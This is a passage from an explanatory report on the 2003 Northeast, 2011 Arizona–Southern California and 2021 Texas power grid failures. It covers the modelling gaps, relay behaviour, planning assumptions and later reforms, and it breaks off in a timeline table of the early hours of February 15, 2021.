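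The trees made the line ratings in everyone's models wrong. A contingency analysis that used Harding–Chamberlin's full rating overstated the current the line could carry that afternoon by more than a factor of two. The trees were also a common cause of three line failures in 36 minutes, and the N-1 rule covered only the first. NERC judged it extremely unlikely that three such failures would happen independently in about half an hour in calm weather.

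The models also had different emergency ratings for Sammis–Star, the line whose loss began the cascade. FirstEnergy used 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure that combines ordinary and reactive power), while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 would have been acceptable to FirstEnergy's operators but an emergency to operators at the other three.

### From Sammis–Star to New York

With the three lines gone, their power moved onto the smaller 138,000-volt lines around Akron. These did overload and sag, and they began failing at 15:39. The loss of one of them pushed Sammis–Star above 120% of its rating. Two seconds later, Sammis–Star's zone 3 relay tripped the line because of the overload and low voltage, although there was no short circuit on it. This cut the last high-voltage path into northern Ohio from the southeast.

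Over the next five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped in the same way, through zone 3 relays or zone 2 relays with a similarly long reach. All the relays operated as set. The Task Force concluded that they did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it, because a relay trips an overloaded line far sooner than heat would make it sag and fail. The Dale–West Canton line had carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. If the other lines had lasted as long, operators might have had 15 minutes to an hour to recognize the problem and shed load.

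When power could no longer reach Cleveland and Detroit from the south and west, it surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Relays cut those paths too, which left the Northeast as an electrical island without enough generation. It soon broke into smaller islands. Most of New England kept its power because its own supply and demand came back into balance. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

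### How much load shedding would have stopped it

The Task Force's simulations indicate that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about 22% of the area's demand, before the Sammis–Star line tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. The investigators also simulated cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before 15:41. The 1,000-megawatt cut would have reduced the load on the Star–South Canton line from 91% to 81% of its emergency rating, but a tree had already tripped that line twice and might well have tripped it again.

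NERC's figures are higher, at 2,000 megawatts after the loss of Star–South Canton or 2,500 after a substation failure at 15:59. Both investigations found that the amount needed grew quickly as more lines failed.

These results come from simulations that assume someone sheds the load at once. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for shedding load when voltage fell, and could disconnect few of its customers remotely. The Task Force thought it might already have been too late by 15:46, when the control rooms began to understand their situation. In practice, the time to act was probably the 36 minutes between the first and third line failures, when FirstEnergy's operators did not know that anything was wrong.

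### Was it a software bug?

In the popular version of the story, one bug blacked out the Northeast. The Task Force instead names four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the Cleveland-Akron area was, particularly its voltage.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognize that their grid was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy did not control the trees.
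- MISO and PJM did not give effective help in diagnosing the problem.

NERC's investigators used a stricter test, counting something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it. They left out the first group, since a voltage collapse did not start the sequence, and kept the other three. They also excluded "inanimate events", such as a failed alarm program, and listed only people's decisions and omissions. For example, FirstEnergy had no way to detect an alarm failure, although the alarms had failed before, and its staff did not fully test the software after restarting it.

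The evidence weighs against blaming the blackout on a single bug, even though any technical fault looks organizational if investigators trace it back far enough. Fixing the bug would have made a blackout less likely, but the trees and MISO's faulty model would have remained. Working alarms would have told FirstEnergy about the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line at 15:05, but NERC found that the company did not have enough spare generation in the right places to relieve the overload within 30 minutes, and had no effective plan for reducing load.

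Tree contacts, poor training and operators who could not see the state of their grid had also featured in earlier blackouts, including those of 1965 and 1996. NERC admitted that it had no systematic way of tracking whether companies acted on the lessons from those blackouts.

### What a proof would have had to assume about its sensors

Formal verification could have dealt with the race condition, which concerns only the program itself. A proof that a controller keeps the grid safe is harder, because the controller acts on an estimate of the grid's state. Write x for the true state and x̂ for the estimate. The guarantee then has roughly this form:

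if |x − x̂| ≤ ε at all times, the controller's actions keep the grid within its limits

Here ε is the largest error the proof allows. The condition did not hold on August 14, 2003. It includes several unstated assumptions: that readings are recent, that the list of lines in service is correct, that no alarm means no change, and that a line can carry its rated load.

Software can check some of these during operation. A controller could send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and, if it didn't arrive, stop treating the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was normal. FirstEnergy would then have known about the alarm failure by about 14:15, 50 minutes before it lost the Harding–Chamberlin line. The check would have to run on separate equipment, because the alarms and many of the charts depended on the same two servers.

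The controller would still need a safe response. A sound overapproximation has to treat every line whose status is unconfirmed as possibly out, including Harding–Chamberlin, and the simulations show that the grid was not N-1 secure with that line out. To satisfy the proof strictly, the controller might have had to shed load in Cleveland while every line there was in service and within its limits. Confirming the lines' status another way would have been much less disruptive, and a person could have done it with the working displays or a telephone.

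The trees are a harder problem because no instrument measured the clearance. A controller would have had to rely on the last survey and a maximum growth rate for the trees. To use invented figures, if a survey found 10 feet to spare and trees grow at most 4 feet a year, the line's rating would hold for two and a half years, after which the proof must use a lower rating. A five-year cutting cycle would be too long to maintain the original rating.

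### Losing monitoring tools today

NERC's standards now address the kind of failure that occurred in 2003. TOP-010, which took effect in 2018, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails, and TOP-001 requires an assessment of real-time conditions at least once every 30 minutes.

Monitoring tools still fail regularly. NERC analyzed 521 failures of control-room systems that companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 231 that lasted more than 30 minutes from 2020 through 2024. That is about half as many per year, though the two counts may not use the same criteria. Of the 42 in 2024, 27 involved a complete loss of monitoring or control, but none led to a loss of customers, generation or lines.

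This suggests that the grid usually survives losing the tools because it is usually in good condition when they fail. But the tool outages in the 2020–2024 data lasted 77 minutes on average, and in 2003 the grid went from its first major line failure to an uncontrolled cascade in 60 minutes. NERC's 99.992% availability figure is reassuring only if the tools don't tend to fail when the grid is under stress.

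The causes are often mundane. In some of the 2024 cases, operators at one site were using servers at another and lost access to them when the connection failed, in one instance because a software license had expired. PJM (2025), summarizing NERC's lessons from such a failure, recommends redundant data paths and robust "heartbeat" signals, which each machine sends regularly to confirm that it is still working. Switching to a backup can also go wrong, and NERC (2026) issued a lesson in June on a "failover event" in a control system.

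State estimators and contingency analysis failed 10 times in 2024, up from 6 the year before. The main reason was the modeling of neighboring grids. Many companies have extended their models beyond their own borders, partly so that operators can see problems on neighboring systems, which missing data again prevented in Arizona and Southern California in 2011. A larger model depends on more data from other companies, and an unreported change on another company's grid can stop it from solving, as the Stuart–Atlanta line outage did to MISO's model in 2003. NERC urges companies to tell their neighbors about new and retired equipment well in advance.

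## The 2011 Arizona–Southern California blackout and the limits of what operators could see

MISO's model covered a large region in 2003 but stopped working because it was missing one line outage in another coordinator's territory. Most operators in the southwestern United States had models that barely reached past their own borders when the loss of a single power line in Arizona caused a blackout on September 8, 2011. Within 11 minutes, San Diego and parts of Arizona, California and Mexico had lost power. The N-1 rule requires a grid to survive such a loss, and this grid had survived the loss of the same line two months earlier.

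The joint inquiry by FERC and NERC (2012) counted about 2.7 million customers without power, some for up to 12 hours. A customer usually means one meter, and FERC (2015) puts the number of people at more than 5 million. The lost demand came to about 7,800 megawatts:

| Operator | Megawatts lost | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 4,293 | 1.4 million |
| Comisión Federal de Electricidad, in Baja California | 2,150 | 1.1 million |
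| Imperial Irrigation District (IID), in southeastern California | 929 | 146,000 |
| Arizona Public Service (APS) | 389 | 70,000 |
| Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency | 74 | 5, plus some of APS's |

### Three routes into San Diego

Power reached the San Diego area by three routes. The southern route included the 500,000-volt line from Hassayampa to North Gila, in Arizona. The northern route was five 230,000-volt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third route ran between them, through the smaller networks of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID) and the Western Area Power Administration, which operated at 230,000 volts and below. These networks mainly served local customers, but they also carried some of San Diego's power because they connected to the larger lines at both ends.

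That afternoon an APS technician was isolating a capacitor bank at North Gila. The technician wrote a completion time beside the wrong step of the instructions, skipped two steps as a result, and opened a switch that was still carrying current. The arc caused a short circuit, and relays correctly tripped the line.

The line had been carrying 1,391 megawatts. About 77% of that moved to the northern route and the rest to the two smaller networks. At Coachella Valley, two transformers linking IID's 230,000-volt and 92,000-volt equipment jumped from 83% of their normal rating to 130%. IID had set their relays to trip at 127%, and both were out of service within 40 seconds. Most of the later failures pushed more current onto the northern route, where a protection scheme would cut all five lines if the total stayed above 8,000 amperes:

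| Time | Event | Amperes on the northern route afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | Both Coachella Valley transformers trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips, and 444 megawatts of IID's load follow | 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers near Yuma, Arizona, trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | Four more transformers and a Yuma power plant trip | 7,800 |
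| 15:37:55 | IID's El Centro–Pilot Knob line trips | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | A protection scheme disconnects 432 megawatts of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme trips the S Line, between IID and San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts the northern route | 0 |

The Ramon transformer stayed in service four minutes longer than it should have because its relay was mistakenly set to trip at 207% of the normal rating instead of the 120% IID had intended.

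The scheme that disconnected the Mexican generators was supposed to protect an IID transformer at El Centro from overload, but that transformer was loaded to 38% of its normal rating. According to the investigators' simulation, if the scheme had tripped only the S Line and left the generators running, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amperes. IID's grid would still have collapsed, but San Diego would probably have kept its power.

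Once the San Onofre scheme acted, San Diego, Baja California and Yuma formed an electrical island with far too little generation. Automatic load shedding disconnected up to 75% of San Diego's demand in 1.3 seconds. But generators in Mexico and then San Diego tripped as the frequency fell, and the whole island had lost power by 15:38:38. San Diego Gas & Electric's later simulation of the load shedding indicated that the island should have survived. The regional model used for such simulations left out the generator trips.

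### What the operators' models left out

NERC's standards applied to the "bulk electric system", which generally meant equipment above 100,000 volts. The Coachella Valley transformers fell outside it because their lower-voltage side was at 92,000 volts, so most of the surrounding operators did not study them. But voltage was a poor guide to importance, since about 12% of the lost line's flow, or 168 megawatts, went through IID's 92,000-volt network. A draft study for the Mexican utility had pointed to this problem in January 2011, and IID had received a copy.

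The second gap was in how IID's contingency analysis modeled the neighboring grids, which it represented as imaginary generators at the far ends of IID's connecting lines. This simplification, called a boundary equivalent, can reproduce the power crossing a border at a given moment, but it can't show how that power will change when a line on the other side fails unless it also represents the paths beyond the border. IID's software therefore could not properly test the loss of the Hassayampa–North Gila line, and its operators did not learn in real time that the line had tripped.

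Studies done the day before could have covered some of this, but APS did none and relied on seasonal studies and a manual of prepared responses. IID was supposed to study each day separately, but between April and October 2011 it ran the calculations at most twice a week on average and reused old results on the other days. For conditions outside its territory, it used a model of peak summer demand in which nearly every power plant was running. By September, maintenance had begun, and the model included over 1,000 megawatts more generation in the affected area than was available. It showed 1,118 megawatts flowing on the Arizona line, when the actual flow was 1,391. More than 600 megawatts of the missing generation was at one Mexican plant, whose outage California's grid operator had posted on its public website.

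The regional coordinator, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), knew about that outage and had the Coachella Valley transformers in its model. It still failed to predict the overload because its study used inaccurate figures for power exchanges between areas. When WECC repeated the study after the blackout with the actual exchanges, it found that losing the line would overload the transformers past their trip point. Even with a correct result, WECC might not have noticed the problem, because it had not marked the transformers for monitoring.

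The San Onofre scheme was in effect a backup controller, but nobody had studied or modeled what it would do to the wider grid. Southern California Edison, which owned the scheme, classified it as a "Safety Net", a last resort for events outside normal planning, and believed that such schemes did not need study. The investigators later simulated the scheme operating by accident on an otherwise normal day and found that it could black out San Diego when the city's utility was serving more than 3,500 megawatts, as it had for 851 hours in 2010.

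Operators also had less time than they thought. California's grid operator was monitoring a 2,500-megawatt limit on the northern route and believed it had 30 minutes to bring the flow back under it. It called up power plants that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. Nobody was monitoring the 8,000-ampere trigger, equivalent to about 3,100 megawatts. San Diego Gas & Electric estimated that it could have shed 240 megawatts in about two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. At the same ratio of megawatts to amperes, this would have lowered the current by about 600 amperes, which might not have been enough on its own.

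WECC's coordinators also expected the Arizona line to return within minutes, because APS had told them it would. But the voltages at its two ends had drifted about 72 degrees apart in phase, and a relay blocked reconnection above 60 degrees. APS had no way to measure this angle while the line was out of service.

### The warning on IID's screen

Forty-four minutes before the line tripped, IID's contingency analysis calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would push the other to about 139% of its normal rating, well past its trip point. The result appeared in color on a page that operators had to open, without an audible alarm or pop-up message, and the operator on duty was not looking at the page. IID's software was working as designed, unlike FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003.

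The warning concerned the loss of a transformer, but the remedy would also have helped with the loss of the Arizona line. Generating more power near San Diego and less in Arizona would have reduced the load on the transformers. In the investigators' simulation, shifting 600 megawatts this way kept the transformers at about 111% of their normal rating after the line tripped. That is slightly above their emergency rating of 110%, but far enough below 127% to keep them in service.

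IID probably would not have acted even if the operator had seen the page. The same warning had appeared on several days that summer, and IID's practice was to wait for the first transformer to fail and then start more generation. Its fastest turbines took about 10 minutes to reach full output. On most days that would have been just fast enough to save the second transformer, but FERC and NERC found at least two days, including September 8, when it would have been too slow.

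According to IID's plan for that day, if both transformers were lost, Ramon would trip, the S Line would overload, and the protection scheme would disconnect the generators in Mexico. IID knew much of this later sequence but did not know that losing a line in Arizona could start it. APS, which operated that line, did not know how its loss would affect IID.

### Two areas that pass separately and fail together

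A small example shows how this can happen even if everyone does the required calculations correctly. Suppose a city receives 1,000 megawatts over three parallel paths. Area A owns two lines, A1 and A2, each with a limit of 950 megawatts. Area B owns the third path, which runs through two identical transformers side by side. Each transformer trips above 120 megawatts. The impedances divide the flow between A1, A2 and B in the ratio 7:2:1. (The transformers contribute so little impedance that losing one doesn't change B's share.)

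Area A's operators test its lines on the assumption that B will keep carrying 100 megawatts. If either A1 or A2 fails, the other has to carry 900 megawatts, which is within the limit, so A passes the N-1 test. Area B's operators assume that A will keep sending it 100 megawatts. If one transformer fails, the other carries all 100, so B passes too.

The real grid fails the test:

| Megawatts on each path | A1 | A2 | B |
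|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 700 | 200 | 100 |
| A1 fails, in Area A's model | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| A1 fails, in reality | 0 | 667 | 333 |
| B's transformers then trip | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

When A1 fails, A2 and B split the flow 2:1. B's two transformers each get about 167 megawatts and trip. A2 then carries all 1,000 megawatts, exceeds its limit, and trips as well.

Area A's model is not a sound overapproximation, although it looks cautious at first because it overstates the initial load on A2. It allows only one behavior from B, a constant 100 megawatts, when the real flow can be anything from 0 to 333. More accurate calculations inside either area would not reveal the problem.

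### What a sound contract would have to say

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when a system is too large to verify as a whole. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they verify each part separately, under stated assumptions about the others. This proves something about the whole system only if they also prove that the other parts satisfy those assumptions. Circular guarantees need particular care, because "A is safe if B is safe, and B is safe if A is safe" is true even when both fail. A valid argument has to show that neither part can be the first to violate its guarantee.

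In the example, nobody had promised to keep B's flow at the assumed 100 megawatts. A sound contract would replace that assumption with two obligations. Area A would guarantee that no single failure on its side sends more than 240 megawatts through B, and Area B would guarantee that its path stays connected at any flow up to 240 megawatts when both transformers are in service. B would also have to tell A its path's impedance, or at least a bound on it, so that A could calculate B's share of the flow.

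Under this contract, the total can't exceed 720 megawatts, because B receives a third of it when A1 fails. The city would have to get the other 280 from local power plants or do without. If B's transformers can safely carry 167 megawatts each, raising their trip settings would be cheaper.

The contract needed in 2011 would have been similar but longer. It would have needed to use relay settings instead of equipment ratings, because the Coachella Valley transformers tripped at 127% regardless of what they could physically withstand. It would also have needed to include the S Line and San Onofre schemes, since each could suddenly move power into another operator's area. Operators would have had to recalculate it as plants went out for maintenance. The breach was narrow, at 130% against a trip setting of 127%, so even a rough calculation that included the right equipment might have been enough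 to prompt action.

Contracts have a practical advantage over a shared model of everything because they let companies reveal less. APS told the investigators that market concerns made it hard to get information about other areas' generator outages. When the inquiry finished, fewer than 30 of about 100 organizations in the region had signed a common nondisclosure agreement for sharing data. But with dozens of areas connected in parallel, someone still has to check that all the contracts are compatible. Nobody did this in 2011, when four regional groups made separate seasonal studies and the Arizona line and IID belonged to different groups.

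WECC's approach to operating limits made the gap harder to notice. It recognized none of the special limits that mark a risk of cascading, reasoning that operators who stay within studied conditions will never face that risk. That argument is valid for conditions that have been studied, but nobody had studied those of September 8. Just before the line tripped, it was at 78% of its ordinary limit and the northern route was at 59%. The inquiry found both limits invalid because they did not account for IID's transformers or the protection schemes.

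### What changed after 2011

Some repairs were quick. IID required its operators to keep the contingency results on display and began adding an audible alarm. WECC started monitoring the Coachella Valley transformers, and California's grid operator began receiving data on their loading. IID also planned to raise the transformers' trip setting to 150%. However, it corrected the Ramon transformer's setting from 207% to the intended 120%. FERC and NERC said this change made another cascade more likely. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* lists 51 activities to address the inquiry's 27 recommendations and NERC's wider concerns, with completion dates running to 2015.

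The penalties also reflected the failure to coordinate. IID agreed to a $12 million penalty, and Utility Dive reports that its violations included not coordinating its plans with neighboring systems. The Energy Bar Association's *System Reliability, Planning, and Security Report* (2015) states that $9 million of this was for reliability improvements beyond what the standards required. APS agreed to a $3.25 million penalty without admitting or denying violations, according to the National Law Review. WECC's penalty was $16 million.

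*Transmission Operations Reliability Standards and Interconnection Reliability Operations and Coordination Reliability Standards* (Federal Register, 2015) set out new national rules in November 2015. They covered outage coordination, the exchange of operating data, and operators' next-day and real-time analyses. NERC explained to regulators how the rules addressed the problems found in 2011. The monitoring of equipment outside the bulk electric system was still under discussion, and regulators ordered three further modifications.

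The problem has since changed form. Models that include neighboring grids introduce new errors, as the failures of state estimators and contingency analysis in 2024 showed. However far a model extends, operators must still make an assumption about whatever lies beyond it. Equipment too small for operators to monitor also remains a concern, as small generators in Spain showed in 2025.

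## The planning model behind the February 2021 Texas grid failure

The blackouts of 2003 and 2011 involved trees, lines and transformers that operators' models left out. Planners at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, did consider the right risks for the winter of 2020–21: high demand, broken-down power plants and weak wind. But they underestimated how high demand could go and how many plants could fail, and they published no scenario that combined all three risks.

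In February 2021, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during freezing weather, some for as long as four days. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives both ERCOT's forecast and the actual figures from the event.

### ERCOT's forecast for the winter

Before each winter, ERCOT published an assessment of how much generating capacity would be left over when demand peaked:

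reserve = resources − demand − outages − lost wind

Resources totaled 82,513 megawatts in every scenario, including 7,070 megawatts of wind power, about a quarter of the turbines' full output. "Lost wind" covers a day with even less wind power. "Outages" covers plants that have broken down or shut down for maintenance.

ERCOT's figure for typical outages was an average over weekday mornings in the three previous winters. For extreme outages it used the 95th percentile, a level that outages should exceed only 5% of the time. For extreme demand it used a 90/10 forecast. The results, in megawatts, were:

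| Scenario | Demand | Outages | Lost wind | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal winter peak | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Low wind | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
| Extreme demand | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme demand and extreme outages | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |
| Extreme demand, extreme outages and low wind | 67,208 | 13,953 | 5,279 | −3,927 |

The figures 16,198 and 9,413 come from subtraction using the other figures. ERCOT did not publish the last scenario. FERC and NERC worked out its result afterward and put it in a footnote.

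The worst published scenario left less than 2,300 megawatts in reserve, which ERCOT treated as a sign that it might have to declare an emergency alert. An alert, which is not itself a blackout, lets ERCOT call on extra resources, such as customers who have agreed to cut their use.

NERC's winter assessment, which industry and policymakers read widely, gave a much more comfortable figure:

(82,284 − 54,935) / 54,935 ≈ 49.8%

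ERCOT's reserve margin was 49.8%, compared with a NERC reference level of only 13.8%. The demand figure used in the margin is the normal peak minus 2,764 megawatts that customers could give up on request. The margin is calculated for normal weather, with nothing subtracted for outages, so the same grid could have a large margin and still be 1,352 megawatts from running out in a scenario its own planners had calculated.

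### The forecast against the event

Demand set a winter record of 69,871 megawatts at 8 p.m. on February 14. Plants began failing rapidly late that night. ERCOT declared an alert at 12:15 a.m. and ordered the first load shedding at 1:20 a.m. Soon afterward, the grid came within minutes of total collapse. The load shedding continued for nearly three days.

| Megawatts | Worst published scenario | With low wind added | February 2021 |
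|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 67,208 | 67,208 | 76,819 (estimate without load shedding or other cuts) |
| Generation unavailable | 13,953 | 19,232 | about 34,000 (average over two days) |
| Outcome | 1,352 to spare | 3,927 short | 20,000 shed at the worst point |

Demand was about 9,600 megawatts higher than in the unpublished scenario, and missing generation was about 14,800 megawatts higher. This comparison is rough, since one figure is a peak and the other a two-day average, but it suggests that the scenario underestimated outages more than demand. Wind could explain at most about a fifth of all the missing generation, because ERCOT was counting on only 7,070 megawatts from it.

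Publishing the last scenario would have made the danger clearer, because it was the only one in which Texas ran short of power, but it probably would not have prepared anyone for what happened. ERCOT shed about five times as much load as that scenario's deficit. The scenario also left out resources that become available only after an alert, and the 2,764 megawatts of reductions that customers had agreed to would have covered much of the deficit. A careful reader might have expected some small rotating outages on a very bad morning.

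MISO, whose territory by then extended south to the Gulf Coast, did publish a scenario with both extreme demand and low generation, which showed a deficit of 5,591 megawatts. MISO also estimated extreme outages more simply, using the highest level in the past five years instead of a percentile. MISO shed much less load than ERCOT in the storm, but this is weak evidence for its planning methods because it could import nearly 13,000 megawatts from the east, where the weather was milder. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts from other grids.

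### Cold as a common cause

Between February 8 and 20, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failures to start. FERC and NERC sorted these by cause for the whole area, not for ERCOT alone:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Freezing | 44.2% |
| Fuel problems | 31.4% |
| Mechanical and electrical problems | 21% |
| Other | about 3% |

Most of the fuel problems were shortages of natural gas, which accounted for 27.3% of the total. The mechanical and electrical problems also became more common as temperatures fell. So cold probably contributed to nearly all of these failures, while also increasing demand for heating. This was a common-cause failure on a larger scale than the one in Québec, where a magnetic storm tripped seven compensators.

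Cold therefore made extreme demand and extreme outages much more likely to coincide than if they had been independent. ERCOT gave its scenarios no probabilities, so it never explicitly assumed independence. But leaving out the case in which everything goes wrong at once is reasonable only if that case is much less likely than each problem alone.

Dependence also affects how large the outages can get. Temperatures fell to 6 degrees Fahrenheit in Austin, 8 in Dallas and 10 in Houston. Average outages on weekday mornings over three winters are poor evidence of how many plants will fail in such weather, because nearly all of those mornings were much warmer. The three winters also came after the February 2011 freeze, which forced blackouts in Texas. Planners needed the distribution of outages given severe cold, and a higher percentile of the ordinary distribution would not necessarily have been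 close to it.

### The loop between gas and electricity

Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half from its January average. Wells froze, some companies shut wells to protect equipment from freezing, and processing plants failed. At the same time, homes needed more gas for heating. Many power plants had bought gas or pipeline space on contracts that did not guarantee delivery, so they were at a disadvantage in competing for the remaining gas.

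Gas facilities also need electricity. When ERCOT ordered load shedding, local utilities cut power to some of the facilities that supplied gas to power plants. This reduced the fuel supply further, which could force more plants offline and require more load shedding.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the grid is short by D megawatts, and each megawatt of load shedding causes the loss of another f megawatts of generation. The amount of load shedding needed, S, has to cover both the original shortage and the new one:

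S = D + fS, so S = D / (1 − f)

In a hypothetical case with a shortage of 15,000 megawatts and f = 0.25, operators have to shed 20,000 megawatts. As f approaches 1, the required amount grows without limit, because each megawatt shed also removes nearly a megawatt of supply. ERCOT's assessment had no term for this effect. Its outage figures were fixed, whatever operators did.

The timing suggests that the loop made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Wells began failing around February 7, more than a week before ERCOT shed any load, and in most regions production fell and recovered with the temperature. The loop would also have been much easier to prevent than the freezing, because utilities can exempt circuits from load shedding if they know which ones supply gas facilities.

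### Plants that failed above their design temperatures

A power plant's design basis is the most severe conditions its equipment is supposed to withstand. For cold, owners state this as a minimum air temperature. FERC and NERC found that 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures above the unit's stated minimum. The units involved had a combined capacity of about 63,000 megawatts.

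Even if ERCOT had simulated the storm hour by hour with a perfect weather forecast, and had removed each plant when the temperature fell below its stated limit, the simulation would still have missed about four-fifths of the freeze-related outages. Those plants failed at temperatures above their stated limits. FirstEnergy's line ratings had a similar flaw in 2003, when a line failed at 44% of its rating because a tree had grown underneath it.

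Air temperature may also be the wrong measure. Wind draws heat from pipes and instruments faster, and freezing rain coats equipment with ice, so a plant can freeze at a temperature it would withstand on a calm, dry day. FERC and NERC recommended that owners account for both when they report their limits. Missing winter weather plans were a smaller part of the problem, since only 26 units in ERCOT, about 7%, had none.

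### A week's warning

ERCOT and its neighbors knew from weather forecasts in early February that an arctic front was coming, and on February 8 ERCOT told power plants and transmission companies to prepare. That week, turbine blades iced over and some gas plants ran short of fuel, but enough generation stayed online to meet demand.

Operators in Texas had a week to respond, compared with minutes or seconds in the earlier blackouts, but their models had missed the effect of the weather on the grid. ERCOT could not reliably convert a forecast of 8 degrees in Dallas into a number of megawatts. To address this, FERC and NERC recommended requiring generator owners to tell the grid operator what percentage of their capacity it could rely on in the cold forecast for their area.

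Better estimates would not have made the plants work, because a week is too short to insulate and heat the equipment at hundreds of sites. But a week is probably long enough to check which circuits supply gas facilities and to warn the public to expect days without power instead of short rotating outages.

### Deaths and costs

FERC and NERC cited a July 2021 news report that put the number of deaths at 210 or more, and they connected most of them to the loss of power. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. *Gina Hinojosa puts ERCOT on notice as Texas braces for winter* (Radcliffe, 2026) gives the Texas health department's final count as 246, including 158 deaths linked to hypothermia. The deaths are hard to count partly because it is not always clear which ones the outages caused. Investigators can easily connect a death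 from carbon monoxide to a family's attempt to keep warm, but it is harder to decide whether someone with a chronic illness would have survived if the heating had worked.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated direct and indirect losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. Officials in several cities told more than 14 million people in total to boil their water because pipes had burst and pumps had lost power. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and pumping stations.

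### How ERCOT assesses winter risk now

ERCOT now publishes a *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy* two months before the month it covers. The outlook for February 2026 (ERCOT, 2025) describes a model that simulates the day of peak demand 10,000 times. In each run, the model draws a temperature, and a lower temperature makes both high demand and cold-related outages more likely. It then subtracts demand and outages from the available capacity and adds emergency resources if the remainder is too small. A result below 2,500 megawatts counts as an emergency alert, and one below 1,500 counts as rotating blackouts.

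This corrects the main structural fault in the 2020 assessment, because cold now affects demand and outages together. For February 2026, the highest-risk hour was the one ending at 8 a.m., with a 1.13% chance of an alert and a 0.97% chance of rotating blackouts. ERCOT considers anything up to 10% a low risk of an alert. About 86% of the simulated emergencies in that hour were severe enough for blackouts. Most of the modeled risk comes from a few extreme runs, so the estimates depend heavily on how ERCOT models extreme cold.

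ERCOT (2025) also described the risk of an alert in December 2025 and January 2026 as low. Capacity had grown by more than 11,000 megawatts since the previous winter.

ERCOT also runs the model with a severe winter storm in every simulation. If demand at 8 a.m. reaches 96,700 megawatts in such a storm, the chance of blackouts is 54.3%. ERCOT puts the chance of demand that high at well under 1%. Publishing the 54.3% figure is a clear improvement on 2020, when the worst combination didn't appear at all. The outlook still includes a reserve margin for ordinary conditions, now 52.8%. ERCOT calculates this margin differently from NERC's 49.8%, but a reader who saw only the 52.8% figure would learn as little about a severe storm as in 2020.

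Several assumptions in the new model deserve attention:

- Cold-related outages at conventional plants range from zero up to the highest level observed in the 2021 storm. A storm that disabled more of them is outside the model's uncertainty set, as the 2021 storm was outside the old one.
- ERCOT assumes that winter preparations prevent 85% of cold-related outages in milder cold, with the benefit shrinking to zero in the coldest 1% of historical conditions. This is suitably cautious, given how many plants failed above their design temperatures.
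- In a severe storm, the model assumes that high prices will lead customers, including bitcoin miners, to cut demand by about 5,000 megawatts at the peak hour. ERCOT derived this from a single storm in January 2024, when it estimated a reduction of about 7,000.
- Load shedding has no effect on the gas supply in the model. The 2021 data include whatever damage the loop did in that storm, but the model can't represent a stronger loop, or a weaker one if utilities now protect gas facilities.

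Last winter tested the method only lightly. Warnken (2026), in *Talk with Texas RE*, reports that the grid got through Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 with one local transmission emergency and no rotating outages. Demand reached 75,572 megawatts, well below the winter record of 80,560 set in January 2025. A winter without blackouts was likely under both a model that put their chance at 1% and one that put it at 5%, so this result can't show which model is closer to the truth.

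NERC has classified no region as high risk for the winter of 2026–27, and Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* does not list Texas among the places with elevated risk. ERCOT told Radcliffe that it has completed more than 5,300 weather inspections of power plants and transmission equipment since the rules changed after 2021, and pointed to new fuel-supply requirements for generators. Inspections are directly relevant to the design-temperature problem because inspectors can check a plant's actual protection instead of relying on the owner's figure.

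ERCOT's *MORA October 2026* (2026), a more recent monthly outlook, reports that the simulation does not capture emergencies that could arise because lines into Far West Texas can carry only so much power. ERCOT expects that it will sometimes have to rely on customers there to use less power in response to high prices when generation is low.

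## How operators kept the Texas grid from total collapse in 2021

ERCOT's winter forecast proved badly wrong in February 2021. As power plants failed one after another early on February 15, operators prevented a total collapse of the Texas grid by ordering utilities to disconnect 10,500 megawatts of demand within 40 minutes.

### The two hours after midnight

ERCOT tries to keep at least 2,300 megawatts of capacity ready to respond almost immediately when the frequency falls. According to FERC and NERC, ERCOT set this amount in 1988 to cover the sudden loss of a nuclear unit and the next-largest unit together. The Texas grid is smaller than its eastern and western neighbors and is not synchronized with them, so losing a given plant lowers the frequency faster there.

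This was stricter than the N-1 rule, but it was a poor match for that night, when the grid had a long run of smaller failures rather than two large ones at once. The grid lost about 6,000 megawatts between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., mostly to freezing, and each failure used up some of the reserve. BloombergQuint's *The Two Hours That Nearly Destroyed Texas's Electric Grid* describes staff watching green dots, each a generator, turn red on a map of the state.

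| Time | Frequency (hertz) | Event | Total load shedding ordered (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | 59.958 | First emergency alert | 0 |
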